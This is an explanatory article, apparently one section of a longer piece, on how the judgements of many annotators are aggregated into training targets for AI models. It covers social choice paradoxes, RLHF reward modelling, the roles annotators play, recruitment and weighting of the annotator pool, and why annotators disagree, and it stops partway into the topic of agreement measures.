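# Training targets built from many people's judgements: when they stay faithful to those people

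## What a composite training target is, and what it means for one to be faithful

Developers train many AI systems on human judgement. They pay people to mark posts as offensive or acceptable, to pick the better of two chatbot replies, or to write good replies themselves, and then adjust a model until its outputs fit what those people supplied. The people disagree with one another, but most training methods require a single target. Developers therefore combine the judgements into a composite target, which can be one label, one score, one text of rules or one way of behaving. Its contributors are annotators, who label, rate or compare a model's outputs, and demonstrators, whose own actions or texts the model learns to imitate.

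A composite target may match what its contributors wanted, or it may be a standard that none of them held. Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group's votes can produce a position no sensible member could hold. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has since produced many similar results. Researchers have only recently applied the theory to language models, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys that work.

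### Three annotators, three items

The smallest case needs three annotators and three yes/no items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | no | yes | yes |
| Annotator B | yes | no | yes |
| Annotator C | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each item gets two yeses and one no, so the majority answer is (yes, yes, yes), which nobody gave. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) studies this effect in referendums and elections, and *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) uses the same pattern of ballots. The effect cannot occur with only two items, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and that member gave both winning answers.

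The result may still be faithful. No annotator gave (yes, yes, yes), but it is the answer closest to the three of them taken together. Each annotator agrees with it on two of the three items, which makes six agreements out of a possible nine. Annotator A's own answer gets only five, because A agrees with all of it but B and C each agree with only one item. B's and C's answers also get five each. Brams and colleagues proved that in any three-item vote, the item-by-item winner has the highest total of agreements minus disagreements.

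### Five tests that come apart

One way to judge a composite is to check whether any contributor gave exactly that answer. The majority answer above fails this test, but failure means less as the number of items grows. In November 1990, voters in Los Angeles County decided 28 propositions, and Brams and colleagues found that none of roughly 1.8 million ballots matched the winning combination. There are over 268 million ways to answer 28 yes/no questions, so more than 99% of them could not have been chosen by anyone. On three environmental bond issues from the same ballots, fewer than 6% of voters chose the winning combination of yes, no, yes, while 26% voted for all three bonds and 25% voted against all three. That mismatch is harder to dismiss because it involves so few questions. Training data is closer to the 28 propositions than to the three bonds. Each annotator also usually judges only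 a small share of the items, so nobody has a complete answer for the composite to match.

Another test is unanimity, meaning that where all contributors agree, the composite should agree with them. Majority voting passes this test item by item, though in the example it passes trivially because the annotators are never unanimous on an item. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) states the test for whole AI systems: if everyone with a stake prefers one available output to another, the system should not produce the other. Pareto efficiency is stricter, and rules out an output if at least one person strictly prefers an alternative and nobody prefers the original. No large AI system will satisfy either condition without exception, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting violations. A tester could sample alternative outputs and look for ones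 that everybody likes better. A more practical method is to run the system with and without people's stated preferences, and count the cases in which everybody prefers the output produced without them. Both conditions are weak tests, and Bachmann and colleagues point out that an output can be Pareto efficient even if it is ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else.

A majority answer doesn't record the spread of views. In the example, a third of the annotators said no to each item, but the majority answer is yes to all of them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a 2026 study of hate-speech labels, links this loss to models that are overconfident on the inputs where people disagreed. It extends the point to language-model training only as a hypothesis, since its evidence covers one boundary in one dataset with one family of models. A soft label, which records the share of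 annotators giving each answer, would keep the two-to-one split on every item but lose how each annotator's answers fit together. The shares would be the same if two annotators had said yes to everything and the third had said no to everything, even though every annotator in the example gave a mix of yeses and noes. To keep the whole pattern, a model would have to act as a mixture, giving each annotator's full set of answers a third of the time.

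A composite can also be internally inconsistent. Suppose three annotators are choosing among three facts for a summary that has room for two. If each picks a different pair, every fact gets two votes out of three, so the majority answer includes all three facts and breaks a limit that every annotator kept. Grandi gives a similar example with a budget, and defines a paradox of aggregation as any case in which each individual satisfies a rule and the combined result violates it. Logically linked judgements, such as two premises and a conclusion, can fail in this way too. But Grandi notes that whenever nobody gave the winning combination, one can construct a rule that every contributor satisfied and the composite breaks, such as the rule that the answer must be one that somebody actually gave. The violation therefore matters only if the contributors hold the rule or the task imposes it. If all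 three annotators do hold that a summary has room for two facts, the composite overrides no unanimous judgement about any single fact, but it violates their unanimous view about the summary as a whole.

Majority voting causes these splits because it processes one item at a time, which discards any information in the annotators' answers about how the items belong together.

The remaining test is endorsement, which asks whether the contributors accept the composite when they are shown it. If a person accepts any package she agrees with on more than half the items, all three annotators accept (yes, yes, yes). This result depends heavily on that assumption, since an annotator who cares mostly about the one item she lost could reasonably refuse. Even if the assumption holds, a majority answer can fail the test. Suppose five people vote on three items. Two say yes to everything, and the other three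 each say yes to only one item, a different one each. Every item passes by three votes to two, but those three people each disagree with the result on two of the three items, so they would vote it down and vote for its exact opposite. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) treats this situation, known as Anscombe's paradox, at length.

*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) records that the paradox cannot occur when the winning sides, averaged across items, include at least three quarters of the voters. If more than half the people agreed with the result on fewer than half the items, average agreement would be below three quarters even if everyone else agreed on every item. So a developer who merges lopsided votes need not worry much about this failure, but one who merges near-even votes cannot assume that the annotators would accept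 the combined result.

People can also endorse a target that none of them proposed. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), Konya, Thorburn and colleagues describe a process that ran from April to July 2024 with more than 100 peacebuilders: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's. The organisers selected statements likely to have support on all sides, partly by ranking each one by its approval in the group that liked it least. A language model distilled the selection into newly worded statements, human experts reviewed them, and the participants voted again. Each final statement won at least 84% agreement on every side. The participants were already committed to peacebuilding, and the selection step had filtered out divisive statements, so the figure does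 not describe Israelis and Palestinians at large. The statements were also not used to train a model.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained the Habermas Machine, which writes a group statement from individual members' opinions and critiques, to maximise the group's endorsement, measured by approval ratings. Their 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The discussants also often changed their minds and converged. Some of the approval may therefore have come from people whose judgements the process had shifted, and a statement the group endorses at the end could be a poor record of what its members thought at the start.

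### From judgements to a trained model

In actual training the combining can be hard to see, and where it happens depends on the material.

The most transparent way to combine people's judgements is to vote on labels. Several people label each item, and the developers keep the majority label as the "gold" answer and train a classifier to predict it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes this as the most common baseline for labelling tasks. The vote happens before training, and anyone with the raw labels can check it.

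In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators first compare outputs, typically two replies to one prompt. Comparisons suit open-ended text because people find it easier to recognise a good reply than to specify one in advance. If several annotators judged the same pair, the developers may merge their votes. The developers then train a reward model, a second model that gives each output a numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the original model's policy, which assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt, so that it produces outputs with higher scores. The policy before this optimisation is called the base policy.

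The step from choices to scores usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model. This is the assumption that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of output A. If two outputs have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of being chosen, and a difference of about 0.69 gives the higher-scoring output a two-thirds chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If one annotator picks A and another picks B, both choices affect the same two scores, and the reward model cannot record that they came from different people. Under ideal conditions, the scores rank outputs in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

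The reinforcement-learning step also has a standard form, which Halpern and colleagues give as maximising

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, base policy)

The KL term measures how far the new policy has drifted from the base policy, and β sets how much drift the training accepts in exchange for higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It adjusts the policy directly so that preferred replies gain probability relative to rejected ones. The composite target then has no model of its own, but anyone with both the trained and base policies can still compute its scores. An output's implied score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the base policy, up to a constant for each prompt.

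Training on demonstrations, or imitation, is the simplest method. Developers adjust the model to make the demonstrators' texts more probable as responses to the same prompts. For language models, this normally comes before RLHF and produces the base policy. When two demonstrators respond differently to similar prompts, training makes both responses more probable, again without anyone holding a vote.

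Halpern and colleagues describe standard reward modelling as treating annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the annotators are there to do.

### What annotators are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators that papers on RLHF tend to conflate. As extension, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who lack the time to judge every case. The annotators should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them freely. As evidence, annotators inform the designers about facts, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. A designer who ignored this evidence would be irrational. As authority, annotators represent the wider population and help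 decide how the system should behave. Their answers give the designers reason to act because of who is answering, even if the designers haven't concluded that the answers are correct.

Each role calls for a different way of running the annotation work.

| Role | Whom to ask | A question that fits | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers do | Which output best fits company policy? | Comparison with the designers' own answers; agreement among annotators | One winning answer is usually enough |
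| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among annotators | One winning answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of those checks is suitable | Keep the shares |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of those checks is suitable | A question of fairness; majority rule is a common starting point |

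The first example, with its three annotators, looks different in each row. Under extension, (yes, yes, yes) could misrepresent only the designers. If they would have said yes throughout, each annotator made one mistake and the vote corrected it. If they would have answered as annotator A did, the vote discarded a fully correct set of answers. As evidence about a fact, the composite is unfaithful if it is false, and a majority can be nearer the truth than any of its members when their errors are reasonably independent. As evidence about a community, a plain yes misrepresents a group in which a third say no. Under authority, complaints would mostly concern procedure, for instance that the designers left people out or overrode the result. The example does fairly well by that standard. Coyne observes that losers have more reason to accept majority rule when they vote on many questions and win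 on some of them, and here each annotator wins twice and loses once.

Authority is the most contestable of the roles, and Coyne answers three objections to it. One is that authority belongs to parents and legal systems, so the word is far too grand for a person rating chatbot replies. Coyne replies that the term covers only the ability to give others somewhat binding reasons on grounds other than expertise, which need not involve commands. Another, more technical objection is that annotators almost always rate outputs for some quality such as harmfulness, so they seem able to supply only reasons for belief. Coyne replies that many prompts are so open, and many cases so hard, that answering amounts to settling the matter. And if the designers simply ask an annotator which output she prefers, she need not be giving evidence about anything.

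The strongest objection is that annotators cannot have independent authority, because the designers set up the process and the annotators answer to them. Coyne points out that organisations can create roles with authority over themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies, and that designers could likewise avoid interfering once the process is running. This shows that annotators could have authority, but it gives little reason to think they have it in most existing pipelines. By Coyne's own account, annotators gain authority only if the designers choose them randomly or representatively and also consent to be bound, and that consent is seldom explicit. Coyne's example of the authority role in practice is jury learning (Gordon and colleagues, 2022), in which the practitioner keeps much of the power by deciding which groups sit on the simulated jury and in what proportion.

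Designers cannot combine these roles freely. Authority and extension are incompatible, because if designers choose annotators who agree with them and overrule them when they stray, the annotators lose the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence also usually conflict, unless the designers specifically want to track the facts or the community's views. Authority and evidence are more compatible. Coyne borrows an analogy with juries from the philosopher David Estlund. People have reason to respect a verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were selected at random.

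Published pipelines seldom fit these categories neatly. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they marked down applicants for annotation work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This is openly acknowledged extension. An Anthropic team that year let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as evidence, but the team also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which brought its own judgement back in. Coyne proposes separate annotation pipelines: extension for style, evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness, and authority for politically controversial questions. Coyne concedes that how to weigh these pipelines when they conflict is still an open question.

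Annotators can also be confused about their role. InstructGPT's annotators had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't specify by whose standard. Coyne suspects that such vague instructions explain part of the low agreement researchers often find among annotators, and he calls for experiments on how much instructions matter. If he is right, some of the apparent disagreement in training data isn't real. For example, if annotator A was guessing at company policy, B was estimating what the public would say, and C was giving a personal opinion, then the two-to-one votes in the table combined answers to three different questions.

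## Whose judgements enter the pool

Before developers combine judgements, they have to decide where to recruit people, whom to turn away, what to put in the instructions, whose work to discard and how much work to give each person. Each of these seemingly routine staffing decisions can remove a point of view from the data, and no method of combining judgements can recover a view that nobody in the pool expressed.

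### From recruitment to dataset

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes one early pool in unusual detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. They also checked how often applicants agreed with them when flagging sensitive text and ranking outputs, and they graded applicants' replies to sensitive prompts. They made the final choice subjectively, using soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and an average grade of six out of seven.

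Nineteen of the contractors later answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and about half the team didn't answer, so the nationality figures are only a rough guide. The skew towards educated people was normal for the field. *A Survey of Large Language Models*, a 2023 overview, lists a good education and excellent English as the usual requirements for annotators.

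Agreement with the researchers is a poor measure of care when the questions involve values. Suppose a screening test has 100 items, and on 30 of them an applicant's community takes the opposite view to the researchers. If she answers every item carefully and matches the researchers on the other 70, she scores 70% and falls below the cutoff. An applicant who shares the researchers' values but makes 20 careless mistakes scores 80% and passes. This result suits the extension role, but if annotators are there as evidence of a community's views, the test excludes some of that evidence.

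Ouyang and colleagues ran two partial checks on whether their pool of annotators was unusual. A second group, hired from the same vendors without screening, agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened annotators. By this measure, screening did not make the team more uniform. The researchers also split the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of annotators in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out annotators with 69.6%. Both results are reassuring about the choice of individuals, but they can't reveal views missing from the vendors' whole workforce.

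Written instructions then narrow what the chosen people can express. While producing training data, the InstructGPT annotators had to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed this priority. The same annotator could therefore prefer one reply in training and another in evaluation without changing her mind. Vague instructions may create spurious disagreement, as Coyne suspects, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of the method, warns that they can also bias the feedback systematically.

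Once the work is under way, developers may remove annotators whose answers look wrong. The same survey describes keeping only those who agree closely with experts. Dropping people who disagree with the rest of the pool has the same defect as the screening test above, since a careful member of a small minority will look like an outlier on every contested item. Some checks avoid this by testing effort instead of opinion, so a careful dissenter can pass checks that inattentive annotators tend to fail. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a large preference dataset, released by Meta, that used a training phase, attention tests and human audits of the reasons annotators wrote for their choices.

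Workload is the least visible of these decisions. Training usually gives equal weight to each judgement, so a person who judges ten times as many items has ten times the influence. Suppose 100 annotators produce 10,000 judgements, but ten of them do half the work. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of equally busy annotators that would represent the range of people as well:

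(total judgements)² / (sum of each person's judgements squared) = 10,000² / (10 × 500² + 90 × 55.6²) ≈ 36

The pool of 100 is now equivalent to one of 36, and anything unusual about the ten busiest people has a large effect on the target. A cap on each person's contribution would prevent this. Ouyang and colleagues, however, kept their team small so that they could communicate closely with people who were doing the task full-time. To save money, they also had only one contractor label most comparisons, so any disagreement on those items was not recorded.

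### What developers disclose now, and AI raters

Later pools are harder to examine. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, audited public documents on six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) from five companies. The developers mostly explained the format of the annotation task, such as whether people compared replies or edited them. They gave little detail on how they selected and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis also criticises recent documents for not disclosing how the companies collected human feedback. The audit covers models up to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

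A broader measure of openness has also worsened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so part of the fall may come from a harder test and different companies. The average covers far more than annotation, but it gives no reason to think that developers have started to describe their annotators more fully.

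Some of the raters are now AI models. Chalkidis describes a shift from large collections of human judgements towards feedback that models generate. Developers usually give a model stated objectives, have it produce or judge replies in line with them, and train another model on the results. A newer technique, deliberative alignment, extends this to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so people don't have to write examples of that reasoning. Outsiders can't tell what share of the judgements still comes from people, because developers keep their data collection private.

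An AI rater is in effect one annotator with a very large workload. If a single model supplies half of all judgements and 1,000 people share the other half equally, the workload formula gives an effective pool of about four annotators. Running the model again adds judgements without adding points of view. Instructions also matter more for an AI rater, because whoever writes its objectives influences every judgement it makes.

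It is hard to say whose views an AI rater represents. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared models' labels with those of human annotators from different groups. Within a dataset, the models tended to agree with the same groups, but the pattern changed from one dataset to another. In one dataset, the models were less likely to agree with men, white annotators and college graduates, contrary to what many people would expect. By far the strongest predictor of agreement was how much the human annotators agreed among themselves. This is partly because a single label cannot match several people who gave different ones. But the finding also means that a developer can't correct an AI rater by looking up which group it agrees with most and adding judgements from the others.

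One proposal is to use several AI raters that represent different communities. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a 2024 method that simulates parts of the population with separate community models, passes their outputs to another model, and weights them by each community's share of the population, such as the shares of Democrats and Republicans. The weights can be correct even if the simulated Democrats and Republicans are caricatures. The 2026 paper starts instead from survey data that record the distribution of human answers to every question.

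### Measuring who is represented

OpinionQA (Santurkar et al., 2023), an early and influential study, compared language models' answers to opinion-survey questions with the answers of demographic groups. According to Gârbacea's *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), the models' answers had a correlation up to 0.3 points higher with those of liberal, educated, Western populations than with those of other groups. The annotators might have caused a gap like this, but so might the text the models learned from beforehand. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know who gave each judgement.

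*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records who gave its ratings. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific. They matched their British and American samples to simplified census data and set quotas elsewhere so that a few countries with many active workers would not dominate. The participants described their backgrounds and values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose themselves, rating the replies without guidelines on what made a reply good. The pool as a whole was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. The British and American samples also drifted from recent census figures, and the researchers could only partly correct them.

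Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how well a model chosen by one group would suit everyone else. They drew random groups from the British and American samples and let each group select the model with the highest average rating. Some groups were representative samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Smaller groups were more likely to select a model that suited the population badly, and drawing a group from only one demographic tended to leave people outside that demographic worse off.

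One American result complicates this. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to select models that suited the whole population better than those selected by 100 representative participants, but non-white people did worse with those models. A developer who checked only the average would have concluded that the all-white pool was an improvement. Even the most popular model in the American sample came top only 45% of the time when people compared it with other models in an opening turn, so whichever model won, most people would have chosen something else. The experiment only selected among finished models, so it shows how a pool affects a selection, and applies to trained targets only by analogy.

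Zhang and colleagues, at Meta, first surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants picked one of four replies, three of which the researchers had written or edited to express different values, such as a religious and a secular response to grief. The researchers then recruited different people in the same countries to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers balanced a subset of 2,215 annotators by age, gender and ethnicity, but avoid calling it representative because, unlike the survey samples, it doesn't match the population on education or region.

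Their comparison of open datasets also includes HH, the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic released in 2022.

| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Median per annotator | Annotators per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | unknown | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The HH annotators averaged nearly 1,500 comparisons each, and the public data don't record which annotator made which choice. In PRISM, influence is spread over many more people, but each gave fewer judgements. Only Community Alignment has a substantial set of prompts that many people judged, which researchers need to see how opinion divides on a single question.

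### Reweighting an unbalanced pool

When a pool doesn't match the population, developers can count some people's judgements more heavily. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the population but only 100 of the 1,000 people in the pool. Each member gets a weight of 0.30/0.10 = 3, and everyone else gets 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. The weights still add up to 1,000, but the group now accounts for 300.

Weighting can change the majority label from harmless to harmful. If 80% of the group and 40% of everyone else consider a post harmful, the overall share who consider it harmful is 44% without weighting and 52% with it.

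The cost is precision, because the result now depends more on a few people. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the same formula as for workloads with weights in place of judgements:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (100 × 3² + 900 × 0.778²) ≈ 692

The weighted pool is about as informative as 692 people drawn at random from the population. For an opinion that divides people roughly evenly, the margin of error rises from about 3.1 percentage points to 3.7. More extreme weights reduce precision much more. If the group had only ten members in the pool, each would need a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would fall to about 105.

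Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how differently the group judges from everyone else. In the 100-member example, weighting raises the group's share by 20 points, so it shifts the result by a fifth of the gap between the group and everyone else. A gap of 40 points shifts the result by eight points. If the gap is less than about five points, the added random error outweighs the shift, and the weighted estimate will usually be slightly worse than the raw one.

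Weighting also assumes that the group's members in the pool resemble those outside it. If the 100 recruits are all young, online and fluent in English, tripling their weight treats their views as the whole group's without adding those of older members who speak another language. Recruiting another 200 people would be better only if the developer looked for them somewhere else.

Developers might also depart from population shares on purpose. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of annotators from that group could count for more. The right weight then depends on how much each group has at stake, which a census doesn't measure. This argument fits best where annotators have some authority over the system's behaviour, because the people most affected then have a claim to a larger say.

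### A representative pool with an unrepresentative target

Correct weights give the 30% group 30% of the vote, but this may have no effect on the final labels. If all its members agree on an item, they need support from about 29% of the others to win a majority. In the original pool, where they had only 10% of the vote, they would have needed 44%. Reweighting therefore changes the majority label only when support among the others falls between these figures. If that support is below 29% on every item, the final labels are the same as if the pool had left the group out.

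Gârbacea gives a similar example, in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, so the trained model becomes direct. Such losses can accumulate, so that a user in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that suits her on none of them, even if the pool contained the right number of people like her.

Small panels make the problem less visible but don't solve it. If three people drawn at random from the population judge each item, the 30% group will supply at least two of them about 22% of the time and so decide those labels, but chance determines which items those are. A larger panel measures majority opinion more accurately, so the share of labels the group decides falls towards zero and the target becomes less faithful to the spread of views.

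Even a representative pool of annotators may have no suitable replies to choose from. Zhang and colleagues found that language models' replies varied much less than people's preferences did. When they asked 21 models their survey questions in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of the human preference scores fell within the range of the models' answers. Annotators usually see about four replies at a time, and only 15% of sets of four contained one that expressed traditional values. A religious annotator shown four secular replies will pick the one she likes best, and the dataset will record only her preference among secular replies.

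As a remedy, they asked one model for four replies that "represent diverse values" instead of sampling four replies independently. The share of sets that included a traditional reply rose to 60%. They then used a model as the judge to simulate consistent preferences for particular values, and trained other models on its choices. Models trained on independently sampled replies matched the intended values barely more often than the original models did, while those trained on the varied replies won about 70–90% of comparisons against the originals. The experiment shows that the options limit what training can learn, but not how much real annotators would gain, because an AI judge made all the choices.

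### Are demographic groups good proxies?

Balancing a pool by age, gender or ethnicity only helps if people who differ in those ways also judge differently. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found such differences. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, producing 27,375 ratings. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they are probably differences in the odds of a higher rating and shouldn't be read as distances on the five-point scale.

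The differences carried over into trained models. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models separately on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores about 3.5 percentage points lower than training on men's. Feedback from liberal participants raised emotional awareness about five points more than feedback from conservatives, and feedback from white participants raised it more than feedback from Black participants by a similar amount. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original replies higher for emotional awareness, so one plausible explanation is that stricter ratings identified more faults for training to correct.

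PRISM provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. One model rose seven places in the rankings when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Africa, and another fell seven places among participants in Asia. But the order of the leading models also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people, so some of these regional shifts may be noise.

Other evidence suggests that a person's group is only a rough guide to their judgements. Within each of Ali and colleagues' groups, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues found a wide range of values inside every country they surveyed. In PRISM, individuals differed in which replies they preferred even when their prompts were nearly identical. One cluster of such prompts came from seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God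 exists. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) studied lists of the values, rights and duties that bear on particular situations. It tested whether people's agreement with the lists varied with eight attributes, including age, race, religion and politics, and found no statistically significant links. That result is limited, because a list that deliberately includes many competing values may give people little to disagree with.

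The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men consider a post toxic. Knowing someone's gender would let you guess their answer correctly only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet an all-male pool and an all-female pool would give the post opposite majority labels. Demographic balance can protect a composite target from a lopsided pool, even though demographics barely predict any one contributor's judgement. Demographic balance becomes misleading when developers treat a few members of a group as spokespeople for the rest, or build an AI rater to imitate the typical member.

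Developers could instead balance a pool on people's stated values, which seem closer to what matters, but these are also only loosely linked to people's judgements. Kirk and colleagues asked participants in advance which qualities they wanted in a reply, and the answers correlated only weakly with the reasons the same people later gave for their choices. The researchers note that the design of the task may partly explain the weak correlation. A more direct method is to have a varied pilot group judge a sample of the actual items, find which differences between people predict their answers, and recruit and weight on those differences.

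The choice of people may matter less than what developers do with their disagreements. Ali and colleagues varied both in the same study. Replacing men's ratings with women's reduced toxicity by 0.035 on their measure. Keeping every rating reduced it by 0.242, which was 0.084 more than keeping only the majority rating. Having more data could explain some of that advantage, since each item had about three ratings and majority voting kept one. But averaging the ratings also left one per item, and it reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping them all.

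Using only the items on which all raters agreed worked worst, cutting toxicity by just 0.039. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the items, so this method discarded most of the training data. An AI model scored the toxicity in all these comparisons, and a less toxic model does not necessarily reflect its raters more faithfully. Ali and colleagues' results show that the merging rule can change a model's behaviour more than swapping one half of the pool for the other.

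## Why annotators disagree, and what merging their labels keeps and loses

Merging labels can repair the data or damage it, depending on why the annotators disagreed. Suppose two annotators mark a post as harmful and a third marks it as acceptable. The labels alone don't show why the third disagreed. A majority vote corrects a mistake if she pressed the wrong key, but it discards the best-informed answer if she belongs to the community that the post jokes about and recognises an in-joke.

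### Where disagreement comes from

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and traces it to the data, the task and the annotators. A slightly finer division is more useful for choosing how to merge labels.

Some disagreements come from slips, which annotators make when they are tired, hurried or inattentive and would probably correct on a second look. Others come from ambiguous items, which have more than one defensible answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Two annotators who know this history can still prefer different answers.

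Instructions can themselves cause disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes annotators who could place a conversation in several categories of harm but treated them as mutually exclusive, for instance marking financial harm and leaving out non-violent crime. Three annotators disagreed about non-violent crime in about 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 23 for hate speech. Three language models reading the same definitions disagreed about non-violent crime in only 84. Models can agree because they share a mistake, but much of the annotators' disagreement probably had nothing to do with their opinions about crime.

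Annotators also know different things. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2019 study in which community insiders and academic annotators labelled gang-related language differently. Annotators hold different values too. According to a 2024 study cited in the same survey, moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or cultural background did.

| Source | Would the same person repeat her answer? | What would reduce the disagreement |
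|---|---|---|
| Slips | Often not | More annotators per item, better working conditions |
| Ambiguous item | Not always, if both readings occur to her | More context, or permission to give several answers |
| Vague instructions | Usually, once she has settled on a reading | Clearer instructions |
| Differing knowledge | Yes | Sharing the information, or asking people who have it |
| Differing values | Yes | Nothing that leaves the values as they are |

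It is hard to say how much of the disagreement in real preference data belongs in each row. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to find out in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets. MultiPref had four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs of replies, and HelpSteer2 had three to five for each of 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred opposite replies and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that standard, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

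The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair. The most common cause was the length of the replies, which contributed to 38% of pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format contributed to 20% and 32%, and a prompt that left the task unclear to 20% and 22%. Errors in a reply, which some annotators miss or take less seriously than others, contributed to 14% and 24%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the replies without questioning the annotators. If one reply is much longer, length is a plausible reason for disagreeing, but one of the annotators may have been careless. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, scoring just under 0.6 on a scale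 that corrects for chance.

### Measuring agreement

Scales of that kind are necessary because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with two annotators:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

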